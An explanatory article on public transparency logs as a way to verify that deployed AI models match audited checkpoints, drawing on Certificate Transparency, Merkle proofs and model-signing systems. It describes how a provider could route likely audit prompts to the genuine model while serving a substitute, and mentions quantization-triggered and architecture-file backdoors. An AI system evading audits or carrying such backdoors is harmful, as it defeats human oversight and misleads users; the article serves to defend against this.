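# Transparency logs for AI model releases

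## The substitution problem and the idea of a public log

A transparency log is a public list designed so that its operator can only add entries. If the operator removes or alters an earlier entry, anyone who checks the list can find out. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued certificates, the small files that tell a browser which website it has reached. In a similar log for AI models, a company would publish a short fingerprint of the model with each release, and outsiders could later check whether the model in use matches the one that somebody tested. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, proposed this for models that anyone can download, and released software for it. This is harder to do for models that developers keep secret, which include most of the strongest models.

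The log has to deal with cases where a developer has one version of a model audited and gives users another. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a checkpoint is one saved set of them. A developer ends up with many checkpoints of what it sells as one product. Suppose it gives checkpoint A to outside auditors, who test models for dangerous capabilities. They spend some weeks on A and find that it refuses to help with, say, growing a pathogen. The developer publishes their report under the product's name, but users of the product then get checkpoint B. B might be A after another month of training, a compressed copy that costs less to run, or a version that refuses less because customers complained. B might be safe, but nobody outside the company has tested it.

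### Why neither side notices

Users and auditors normally reach a closed model through an API, which takes in text and returns text. Each request includes a model name, which the developer's software uses to choose which weights to run. Nothing in the exchange ties that name to a particular checkpoint.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem statistically. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) the same probability for the model actually running. The provider is honest if the two agree for every prompt x that users send, and has substituted a model if they differ for some prompt. Testing this requires answers from the advertised model for comparison. Cai and colleagues worked with open models, so they could run the originals themselves. A user of a closed product has never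 had a copy of the advertised model, and so has nothing to compare the provider's answers with.

The auditors are better placed because they had access to A. They could keep its answers and later put the same questions to the public product. But Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could evade this check. A filter recognises likely audit questions, for instance by their similarity to known benchmark prompts, and sends them to the genuine model, while everything else goes to the substitute. Statistical tests on fresh prompts can still catch some swaps, but they require extra queries and miss others.

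Asking the model to identify itself is nearly useless. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who are you?" to original and compressed versions of four open models, 500 times each. At best, the answers gave a family name and a developer. Direct questions about size or compression got the right answer less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama usually made even the family name wrong. A and B come from the same developer and would give the same name anyway.

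A provider can cause a mismatch in good faith, by compressing weights to save memory or by temporarily rerouting requests to another variant under heavy load. But Cai and colleagues point out that compression or further training can unintentionally change a model's safety, so even a substitute served in good faith is a model that nobody has audited.

### Who might make the swap

The remedy depends on who is cheating. The easiest case to handle is an insider, an employee who puts B on the servers without the company's knowledge. Meiklejohn and colleagues consider this easy for someone with access to a company's model storage. They also cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, so an outsider can sometimes do what an insider can. In this case the company is also a victim and wants to detect the tampering. If releases must go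 through a public log, the company can check the log for entries it did not make.

The company's leadership is much harder to guard against. Executives might order the swap to save money or because B sells better, and they control the servers, the internal records and the company's signing keys. A log entry for B would surprise nobody inside, because the company made it on purpose. Only someone outside can raise the alarm, by noticing that the log lists a checkpoint with no audit report, or that the product runs on a checkpoint missing from the log.

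The log's operator could also help either of them. ImperialViolet (2012), a blog post on the design of certificate logs, concedes that a log only shifts the problem from an issuer who fails to publish to a log operator who promises to publish and doesn't. The post proposes requiring promises from several independent logs and building each log so that its users can verify the operator's work. An operator could also show auditors one list and users another. If a developer ran its own log, the last two culprits would be the same party.

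### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

A mild version of the A/B case happened in public in April 2025. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and promoted its score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, but it came from a different version than the one Meta released. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), credited the score to an "experimental chat version", and according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers reading Meta's documentation soon noticed this detail.

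LMArena confirmed the difference in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, writing that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and said that it would add the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that this version ranked 32nd by 12 April. The drop in rank makes the drop in quality look larger than it was, because scores on the leaderboard are often close together. Some of the experimental version's lead also came from its presentation. It wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, and it fell from second place to fifth when LMArena's correction for style was switched on.

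So the publicly tested model differed from the released one, and Meta knew it. Whether Meta meant to mislead is less clear. The announcement mentioned the experimental version, and the model's name on LMArena contained the word "Experimental". A company trying to hide the difference would have left those words out. The Verge also found no explicit rule against what Meta had done. But Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reports the interview, adds that by his own account he had had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama, so he is a weak witness to anyone's motives. Meta's head of generative AI denied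 that the company had trained on test questions, but that is a different accusation.

The case illustrates how easily one product name can cover two models and how much the discovery depended on luck. Meta had disclosed the difference, and LMArena could test the released weights. If Meta had kept the weights secret and disclosed nothing, outsiders would have had only their impression that the product was worse than its score suggested. Because the case concerned a popularity ranking rather than a safety audit, it is poor evidence that developers swap models after safety tests.

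Meta was not the only provider to test variants that the public never saw. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the same leaderboard, found that a handful of providers could privately test several variants before a release and withdraw the scores they disliked; one of them had tested 27. LMArena, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under its policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a provider that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ. The policy names no method for checking this, and for a closed model Arena has to rely mostly on the provider's written confirmation.

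### DigiNotar and the certificate logs

The web ran into a similar problem in 2011. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, one of the companies that browsers trust to vouch for websites. A certificate is a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular domain, and at the time browsers accepted certificates for any domain from any authority on their list. That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar and issued fraudulent certificates for google.com and other domains. Whoever held the google.com certificate and controlled the network between a user and Google could pose as Google and read the traffic. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that attackers had done this for weeks to about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran, before the certificate became public knowledge on 28 August.

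Laurie, who helped design the remedy at Google, writes in *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar had known of the breach since at least 19 July. The investigators counted 531 fraudulent certificates, which covered 344 domain names according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. The true number may be higher. DShield's *DigiNotar audit* reports that someone had deleted parts of the logs on DigiNotar's servers, and the company could no longer tell which certificates it had issued. It was bankrupt by 20 September.

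*Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that an independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year. This bears directly on the A/B case, because browsers could not tell from a passed audit what the company's machines would sign later. The only full record of what they signed was on the machines that the intruder had broken into.

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that grew out of the affair, moves that record out of the issuer's hands. APNIC's *Certificate Transparency to the rescue* (2017) explains that browsers refuse certificates that do not appear in enough trusted logs, and that domain owners check the logs for certificates they never requested. The browsers' refusal forces an attacker to log a false certificate before using it, but browsers would then accept the certificate, so someone has to read the logs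 to catch it.

The logs offer limited protection, as their designers acknowledged. In a draft standard, Laurie writes that they "do not themselves prevent misissue", but they let the people concerned detect it. An intruder at a certificate authority can still produce a false certificate for google.com, but browsers will accept it only if it is in a public log that Google reads. Users can be harmed after the certificate is logged but before anyone reads the entry. Meiklejohn and colleagues also stress that a certificate's presence in a log does not guarantee that the certificate is good.

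Applied to models, the same bargain would let the developer serve checkpoint B as long as it did so openly. The browser's half of the bargain is harder to apply to closed models. A browser can refuse an unlogged certificate because the website sends it the certificate. Someone who downloads an open model can likewise compare the file with the log and learn whether they received the same version as everyone else or one prepared for them. A person using a closed chat product receives only text, so they have no file to compare with the log.

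### Hashes, signatures and commitments

The fingerprint in such a log is a hash, a short value computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single weight among hundreds of billions gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. An auditor who has noted the hash of A can therefore recognise A years later without keeping a copy. However, a hash doesn't measure how much two files differ, so a harmless compression of A and a dangerous retraining of A would both show up only as different from A.

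A digital signature shows who vouches for a statement. The signer keeps a private key, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private key to compute a value from the exact text of a message. Anyone can check that value with the public key, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the private key. A developer that signs a log entry cannot plausibly disown it later unless it claims that someone stole its key. A signed entry can still be false, because executives who serve B can produce a valid signature on the hash of A.

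A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret in advance, so that its owner cannot later claim a different one. It works like a sealed envelope on a table: nobody else can read the contents, and the owner can no longer change them. In a common construction the owner picks a long random number r and publishes

c = H(r ‖ w)

where H is a hash function, w is the secret (here the weights) and ‖ means that one simply follows the other. To open the commitment the owner reveals r and w, and anyone can recompute c. The random number keeps outsiders from guessing w and testing their guess, which matters more for a short secret such as a password than for a file of weights that nobody could guess. Opening it in public is of course exactly what a developer with valuable weights will not want to do.

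### From the test to the answer

Certificate Transparency had to build a trustworthy list and get people to read it. A model log has to do the same, but having such a list is only one of four conditions that must hold for an audit of A to mean anything to the person reading an answer.

1. The tested model: the auditors, or someone they trust, computed the hash from the very weights that they tested. If they copy it from the developer's email, the developer can send them the hash of B.
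2. The log entry: the public log contains that hash under the product's name, and everyone who looks sees the same entry. The mathematics of append-only logs does most of the work here.
3. The running server: the machines that serve users have loaded weights with that hash. No public list can establish this, and the main proposal is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software loaded on it.
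4. The single answer: the text on the user's screen came from those weights. A developer can run A on some machines and B on others. Cai and colleagues write the result as a mixture, p · P_spec + (1 − p) · P_alt, where p is the share of queries that go to the advertised model and P_alt describes the substitute's answers. If p is 0.95, the developer can truthfully show an inspector a server that runs A, and one answer in twenty still comes from B.

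## How an append-only log proves what it contains

An auditor who tested checkpoint A may want to confirm, a year later, that A's hash is still in the public log. Downloading the whole log and searching it would work for a short list of model releases, but certificate logs are too large for that. A company run by the blogger behind agwa.name, which covers certificates, keeps a copy of every certificate log in a 51-terabyte database. Certificate logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his 1979 doctoral thesis. The tree lets an operator prove that an entry is present by sending a few hundred bytes.

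### Eight entries and one root

Take a small log of eight entries, e1 to e8, each a line of text with a product's name and the hash of its weights. The third entry, e3, records checkpoint A. The rules for building the tree come from RFC 6962, the 2013 specification of Certificate Transparency that Laurie wrote with two colleagues at Google. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish their protocols.) There are two formulas:

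leaf hash = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

parent hash = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

H is SHA-256, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. The operator applies the first formula to each entry to get the leaf hashes h1 to h8. The operator then uses the second formula to join neighbouring hashes, so h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. The operator joins the results in the same way until one hash, the root, remains.

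```
                     root8
                 /           \
           h1234               h5678
          /     \             /     \
       h12       h34       h56       h78
      /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7   h8
     |    |    |    |    |    |    |    |
     e1   e2   e3   e4   e5   e6   e7   e8
```

Each hash depends on everything below it. If someone edits e3, h3 changes, and so do h34, h1234 and the root. The 32-byte root therefore fixes all eight entries and their order.

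The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent an operator from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Without them, the formulas would be H(entry) and H(left ‖ right), and hashing the 64 bytes h3 ‖ h4 as an entry would give h34, which is in the tree. The operator could then produce a valid proof that the log contained a string nobody had submitted. A list of four such strings (h1 ‖ h2, h3 ‖ h4 and so on) would also have the same root as the list of eight real entries. With the prefixes, the input for an entry begins with a different byte from the input for a pair, so two different lists can share a root only if someone finds two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

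Few logs have exactly eight entries, or sixteen, or any other power of two. For other sizes, RFC 6962 puts the largest possible power of two on the left and the remainder on the right. When this log had only six entries, its left half was the first four and its right half was e5 and e6:

root6 = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h56)

Adding two entries changed the root from root6 to root8 but left h1234 and h56 unchanged. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a blog post explaining the design, calls such hashes permanent because the hash of a complete group of entries reappears in every larger tree.

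Finally, the operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, producing a signed tree head. If the operator later presents a different list of the same length, the signature proves that they vouched for the first one.

### Proving that an entry is present

Suppose the auditor holds e3 and the signed tree head for eight entries. The operator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then does four calculations.

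1. h3 = H(0x00 ‖ e3)
2. h34 = H(0x01 ‖ h3 ‖ h4)
3. h1234 = H(0x01 ‖ h12 ‖ h34)
4. root8 = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678)

The entry's position determines whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. If the last result equals the root in the signed tree head, e3 is the third entry in the log. The auditor doesn't have to trust the operator about the three hashes, because to fake a proof for an entry that isn't in the tree, the operator would have to find a false input that hashes to a value in the real tree, which SHA-256 makes infeasible.

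The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and doubling the log adds only one level. A log with a million entries has 20 levels below the root, since 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. Its proof is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a billion entries, the proof would be 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

### Proving that nothing earlier has changed

Now suppose the auditor first visited when the log had six entries and kept the signed tree head from that day. The log has since grown to eight. The auditor wants to know whether the first six entries are still the same, and the operator answers with a consistency proof, again of three hashes: h56, h78 and h1234. The auditor calculates both roots from them:

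root6 = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h56)

root8 = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ h56 ‖ h78))

The first result must match the root the auditor saved, and the second must match the new root. Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, which fix the first six entries. The third hash, h78, covers the entries the operator has added.

Suppose the operator cheats between the two visits by replacing the hash of checkpoint A in e3 with the hash of checkpoint B. This changes h1234. The saved root can only be computed from the old h1234 and the new root only from the changed one, but the proof supplies only one value for h1234, so one of the two checks fails. According to RFC 6962, a consistency proof for a log of n entries contains at most log₂ n, rounded up, plus one hashes, which is 21 for a million entries.

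To detect a rewrite, the auditor must have kept something from before it to compare with the current log. Someone who first visits after the operator has rewritten e3 will see no sign of the change. The proof also doesn't show which list other people have received, so an operator can keep two lists for two audiences and give each audience valid proofs. Detecting that requires a separate defence.

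### How a certificate passes through the log

Certificates enter the logs before any website uses them. When the owner of example.org orders a new certificate, the certificate authority first makes a precertificate, which has the contents of the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The authority signs the precertificate and sends it to several logs. The finished certificate normally has to include receipts from the logs, so the logs issue them for the precertificate. Under RFC 6962, wrongly issuing a precertificate counts as wrongly issuing the certificate itself, so an authority can't excuse one as a draft.

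Each log's software checks that the authority's signature traces back through a chain of signatures to an authority on the log's list. This keeps out spam and shows who is responsible for the entry. The log has to store the whole chain, since otherwise an authority could avoid blame by submitting only part of it.

The operator immediately returns the receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp, in which it promises to add the entry to the tree within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. By convention this is 24 hours, as Aas notes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025), a post for Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that also runs logs. The delay means authorities don't have to wait while the operator updates the tree, but a wrongly issued certificate can be in use for up to a day before anyone can find it in the log.

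The authority copies the receipts into the final certificate and gives it to the website, which sends it to every visitor's browser. The browser uses the logs' public keys to check the signatures on the receipts. When the receipts are inside the certificate, Chrome requires two from different logs if the certificate is valid for up to 180 days, and three if it is valid for longer. These must come from at least two log operators. Google publishes a new list of recognised logs every day, and Chrome stops enforcing the rule if its copy of the list is more than 70 days old.

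So the browser accepts the certificate based on promises from at least two operators. Under RFC 6962, it can show the page first and check the inclusion proof later. Anyone who has seen a receipt can ask for the proof once the delay has run out. If the operator can't produce it, the receipt is evidence that the operator broke a signed promise. But a browser that asks a log about a single certificate compromises its user's privacy by revealing which site they visited. Laurie suggests asking for a batch of certificates from around the same time, or having a trusted third party ask instead.

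A monitor checks every entry in the log for ones that shouldn't be there. It first fetches the signed tree head, checks the signature, downloads all the entries and rebuilds the tree to see whether it gets the same root. After that, it needs only the new entries and a consistency proof each time the log grows.

A model log could copy most of this procedure. A developer would submit the hash before release and publish the receipt with the model. Only the browser's check has no counterpart when the model is closed.

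### Newer logs, and where things stand in 2026

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, formally replaced RFC 6962 but keeps the same tree and the same two prefixes. Operators may now choose among approved hash functions, whereas RFC 6962 required SHA-256. A website may send the inclusion proof along with the receipt, and a client can request an inclusion proof and a consistency proof together. RFC 9162 also gives step-by-step procedures for checking both proofs.

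RFC 6962 described the logs as "untrusted", meaning that nobody would have to take an operator's word, and predicted that people would promptly detect any misbehaviour. The newer specification, RFC 9162, is more cautious on this point. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge in it that an operator can get around the checks by showing different clients different lists. They write that one has to treat each log as a trusted third party until another mechanism closes that gap.

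In practice, the logs have stayed closer to the obsolete RFC 6962. Chrome's policy still refers to its receipt format, and newer logs still accept submissions in the old way. But the way people read the logs has changed because of cost. By August 2025, according to Aas, Let's Encrypt was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in 2013, and running its logs cost nearly a million a year in cloud services. The logs kept their entries in databases of 7 to 10 terabytes each, and one test log failed when its database reached a size limit.

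This also caused problems for the people reading the logs. Monitors repeatedly overloaded the databases by trying to download everything, and when operators limited the rate of requests, the downloads became very slow. Several important logs also missed their 24-hour deadline. A browser can stop trusting a log that misses this deadline, which disrupts everyone who relies on the log and leaves fewer logs available.

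In 2023 the engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed a different way of serving the tree. The operator cuts it into tiles, each a file of 256 hashes or 256 entries, and puts them on an ordinary web server. The operator doesn't have to compute proofs on request, because the reader downloads the relevant tiles and picks out the necessary hashes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* uses the example of a log with 100 million entries, where a typical proof takes three full tiles and a small piece of a fourth, or about 24 kilobytes. A conventional proof for the same log would be 27 hashes, under 900 bytes. The reader downloads nearly thirty times as much, but the operator saves money because a full tile never changes and any cache can hold a copy.

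The tile-based logs at Let's Encrypt also eliminate the merge delay. The log holds a submission briefly, adds it to the tree and only then issues a receipt stating the entry's position. A log of closed models would be tiny by comparison and could easily work the same way, so there would be little excuse for a receipt that promises a future entry.

Chrome began accepting receipts from tile-based logs in March 2025, as DeBlasio announced in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (2025). New logs of this type had to make their entries available within a minute. As a precaution, every certificate still needed at least one receipt from an older log. By November 2025, three operators had tile-based logs that Chrome recognised, and DeBlasio proposed dropping this requirement in *Discussion* (2025). A June 2026 version of Chrome's policy no longer mentions it.

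Let's Encrypt has moved entirely to the new type of log. In December, McPherrin (2025) told other log users in *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only* that the old logs would stop taking entries that week and that many authorities were already using the new ones. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists the old type among the logs it formerly ran. The older design persists elsewhere, since Chrome had said it would keep admitting new logs of that type through at least 2026. Authorities are also less free to leave certificates out of the logs. DigiCert, itself a certificate authority, reports that Chrome's rules required authorities to log all their website certificates by 15 June 2026, including those not meant for browsers.

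The next change would make the log part of the certificate. Signatures that can withstand a quantum computer are large, and a certificate that carries several of them slows down each connection. Google (2026) has said that it has no immediate plan to accept such signatures in traditional certificates. It is working instead on a format with built-in public logging, which Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in an internet draft, *Merkle Tree Certificates*. In some cases, a browser with up-to-date information could then accept a certificate that carries no signatures. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google is already running a trial with the network company Cloudflare. Existing log operators are to join in early 2027, and the rules for further certificate authorities should be final in the third quarter of that year.

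### The same design for software

The tree also works for entries other than certificates. Several software projects use it to log programs, a practice called binary transparency. As with open models, the worry is whether everyone who downloads a file gets the same one, and whether the maker meant to release it. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* lists what each of these logs records and who can check it.

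| Log | What an entry claims | Who relies on the claim | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate logs | An authority issued this certificate for the domain's owner | Visitors to the website | The domain's owner |
| Go checksum database | This version of this module has this hash | Programmers who build with the module | Anyone, by looking for a version with two hashes |
| Sigstore | The holder of this identity made this signature | People who use the signed software | The owner of the identity |
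| USB armory firmware log | This source code, built with these tools, gives this binary | Owners of the device | Anyone who repeats the build |

Go is a programming language, and a module is a package of code that programmers can build into their own programs. Go's database is easy to check because the check needs only the log. Anyone can run a program that copies all the entries, confirms that the copy matches the signed root, and looks for a module version with two different hashes. Two hashes would mean that the log lists two different packages under one version number. The program would not detect malicious code that the author put in the package from the start if everyone got the same copy, because there would be only one hash.

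Sigstore records software signatures together with the signer's identity. Anyone can confirm that a signature is mathematically valid, but not that the named developer made it, because someone who takes over the developer's account can produce signatures that look the same. Only the developer can recognize an entry they didn't sign, so no one checks who signed the entries they don't read.

The USB armory is a computer about the size of a memory stick. The log for its firmware, the software built into it, allows the most thorough check of the four. Each entry lists an exact version of the source code, the tools for building it and the hash of the finished binary. Because the source is public and the build produces identical bytes each time, anyone can rebuild the binary and check whether the hash matches. The log also stores a signature with each release, so the owner of the release key can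 spot an unauthorised one. A matching hash shows only that the binary came from that source, and someone still has to read the source to judge whether it is safe.

A log of closed models could easily use the same check as the Go database. Without access to the weights, outsiders could see that a developer had recorded two hashes under one version name. But only people who have handled the weights that the auditors tested could confirm that a recorded hash matches those weights. In that respect the entry is more like a certificate or a Sigstore signature, where one party knows whether an entry is true and everyone else relies on that party to report a false one. Outsiders cannot rebuild the model from source, as the firmware's users can, when the developer keeps the weights and training data secret.

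### Visible claims and true claims

"Verifying" a log can mean any of four checks distinguished by transparency.dev: that an entry is in the log, that the log has only grown, that everyone sees the same entries, and that the entries themselves are correct. The first three are checks on the operator, and standard software can do them without understanding the entries. The fourth requires someone to read the entries and know what they should contain. People can easily do some of these checks and believe they have done them all.

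A log's operator can prove that an entry is present, but the log alone gives no similar proof that a search has returned every match. If someone asks a model log for all the entries under one product name and gets back only the hash of A, the operator may have left out an entry for B. To rule this out, the person must download the whole log or use a monitor that has, unless the operator has added a verifiable map, a structure that makes search results checkable too.

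transparency.dev compares a log to security cameras in a shop. If somebody watches the screens, staff can stop a thief at the door, and if nobody does, the recording only helps to reconstruct the theft afterwards. Even a watched log may not lead to any action. Laurie gives two reasons why a valid receipt doesn't make a certificate genuine: the domain's owner may not have looked at the log, or may have looked and complained to an authority that refused to revoke the certificate.

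If all the checks on the operator succeed, everyone sees the same claims in the same order, and nobody can change or withdraw one unnoticed. The claims can still be false. If a developer logged weights A but ran weights B, the inclusion proof for A and all later consistency proofs would still be valid. But the developer would have left a signed and dated public statement about which weights it had released. If an employee or investigator later obtained the weights from a server and hashed them, anyone could compare the hash with the log entry.

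## What a log entry for a model would have to record

In the log of eight entries, e3 was a line of text with a product's name and the hash of its weights, as if the weights were one file. A large model is usually a directory of files. Several of them hold the weights, and smaller ones describe the model's architecture and how it splits text into units. To get a single hash, the developer hashes each file, writes the results into a list, or manifest, and hashes the list. For a small model the manifest might look like this (the hashes are invented and shortened):

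```
architecture.json      5f1c...
tokenizer.json         a07e...
weights-part-1         c2d9...
weights-part-2         91b4...

hash of the four lines above:  7be2...
```

The log entry needs only the last value, 7be2. If anyone changes one weight in the second part, the fourth line and the last value both change. An auditor who kept only 7be2 can detect the change, but would need the whole manifest to tell which file changed.

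A log entry would also have to cover the small files. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention backdoors that an attacker can plant by changing only the architecture, for instance by editing the file that defines it. The weights stay the same, so a hash of the weights alone would not reveal the attack.

The signing software from Meiklejohn and colleagues cuts large files into 1 GB pieces, hashes each piece, and then hashes the list of results. On a server with 128 virtual processors, this took about one second for the 30 GB of Llama 3.1 8B and 32 minutes for the 2,276 GB of Llama 3.1 405B. Users can change the piece size, but a different size gives a different hash for the same file. The log entry therefore has to state the hashing method, or an auditor with the right weights could conclude that they are the wrong ones.

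Developers change a model's files for ordinary engineering reasons between testing and release. Quantizing stores each weight with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Re-sharding divides the same weights among a different number of files, often to suit a different number of chips. Developers may also convert the files to a format their serving software requires. All three change the hash of the manifest, but only quantizing changes the values of the weights.

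*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) avoids some of these false alarms by hashing the tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up the weights, in a fixed order regardless of which files they are in.

| Change | Do the weights change? | Hash of the file manifest | Hash of the tensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantizing | Yes | Changes | Changes |
| Re-sharding | No | Changes | Stays the same |
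| Converting the format, with each number stored as the same bytes | No | Changes | Stays the same |
| Editing the architecture file | No | Changes | Stays the same |

The last row shows the drawback of hashing only the tensors. An entry could include both hashes, so that a reader can tell a re-sharded model from a retrained one and still notice an edited architecture file.

For quantized models, Sharif proposes a signed record that links the new files to the originals by listing both hashes, the conversion tool, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. A reader could then reject a model with unusually large errors. This would catch crude tampering, but Sharif also reports an attack, with a success rate of 88.7%, in which a model looks harmless at full precision and misbehaves once quantized. If an attacker prepares the original weights so that ordinary rounding brings out the bad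 behaviour, the errors will look normal, so it is safer for auditors to test the quantized model that users will get.

### What existing systems record

Sigstore's model signing comes closest to a working log of models. The project's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the software, developed with the chip maker NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others. To sign a model, a developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a newly made key to that identity and typically expires after ten minutes. The developer signs the model's hash with the key and sends the hash, signature and certificate to Sigstore's log, Rekor, which returns an inclusion proof. Nobody needs the private key after that, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

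Sigstore's records are meant to stop a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name. But if the company itself swaps one checkpoint for another, it can sign both, and neither record would show which one the auditors tested or which one the product runs. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that a signature alone doesn't show users what a model does or how its developer produced it. The identity in the certificate may also belong to an employee or an automated training job, so outsiders need to know which identities may sign for the company.

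*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system designed at Intel Labs that records more of a model's history. At each stage of production, software hashes the inputs, such as training data or earlier weights, and the outputs. It also records what ran and signs the record with a key from a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a reader can trace a finished model back to its data. The log also contains "golden values", the known good hashes of the model's files. To check a file, someone compares its hash with the golden value, checks that the recorded steps ran as expected, and follows the chain of records back as far as they like.

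In the A/B case, such a chain could show that B is A after another month of training, which neither a bare hash nor a Sigstore signature can do. But a golden value shows only that a file is the one its producer intended, so B could have one too. Atlas also depends on the log's operator being honest and keeping the golden values accurate. Spoczynski and colleagues expect some model vendors to run the log themselves, and such a vendor would not be an honest operator if its leadership ordered the swap. The prototype added less than 8% to training time, but the team tested it only on fine-tuning two small language models, so the result may not carry over to the largest training runs.

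Sharif addresses the A/B case more directly, listing "silent substitution" of a weaker model among the threats. In this scheme, a provider signs a deployment record whenever it puts a model into service. The record ties the model's name and weights hash to a date, a chip-generated statement about the machine, and a key for signing answers. The proposal is a draft, not a standard. Sharif submitted it alone on 31 March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and this one expired on 2 October.

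Sharif uses the tree from Certificate Transparency to hash training data, but the scheme has no public log. Providers publish the signing keys on their own web servers, where they could show different keys to different people. Sharif recommends that a provider keep a replaced key in public view for 30 days. After that, only the provider's archive has it, so someone investigating last year's answers would depend on the company under investigation. The records also have no place for an audit report, a system prompt or a safety classifier. A later draft, Flores's *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026), proposes that a provider sign a model identifier together with its own identity. If that identifier is only a product name, answers from A and B would carry the same identifier.

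### Claude Fable 5 and the serving configuration

The weights only partly determine a model's answer. The developer also chooses a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Classifiers, which are separate programs, may block a request, and routing rules may send it to another model. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, can alter the model's behaviour, as can the number format and the rule for picking each next word. Together these make up the serving configuration, all of which the developer can change without altering the main weights.

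Anthropic released two products with the same weights on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests, Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 has additional classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, because about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts triggered a refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. A log that recorded only weights would show the same hash for both products.

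The first edition of the system card also described safeguards that "will not be visible to the user", in a passage that Anthropic has since removed but Willison (2026) quotes. If a request concerned the development of frontier language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that shift the model's internal calculations while it runs), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which usually means an adapter. Anthropic expected these safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. None of these methods requires changing the main weights files, so the weights hash would have been the same for users who got degraded answers and users who got normal ones.

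Researchers protested, and Anthropic withdrew the policy within 48 hours, according to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told WIRED, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported. Anthropic said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and the API would return a reason for each refusal, according to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*. In the system card it revised on 11 June, Anthropic acknowledges that the original safeguards "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The company still called the product Fable 5 and mentioned no new weights in the list of revisions.

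Anthropic had announced the policy, though only in a 319-page document, so this was not a secret swap. Its stated reason was that it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. But the episode shows that a developer could build and launch a way of degrading answers to selected requests without changing the weights or telling the people who made those requests.

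*Notes on Inference Integrity*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, builds a general argument on this case. Anthropic's published constitution describes how the company wants Claude to behave, including that Claude should be open about any way it is failing to help. The hidden safeguard worked against that aim without any change to the constitution. Forethought argues that a company could likewise make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or make an impartial one favour a government. It could make such a change for a single political party or person, and reverse it quickly. Once a company has built this capability, governments could also press the company to use it.

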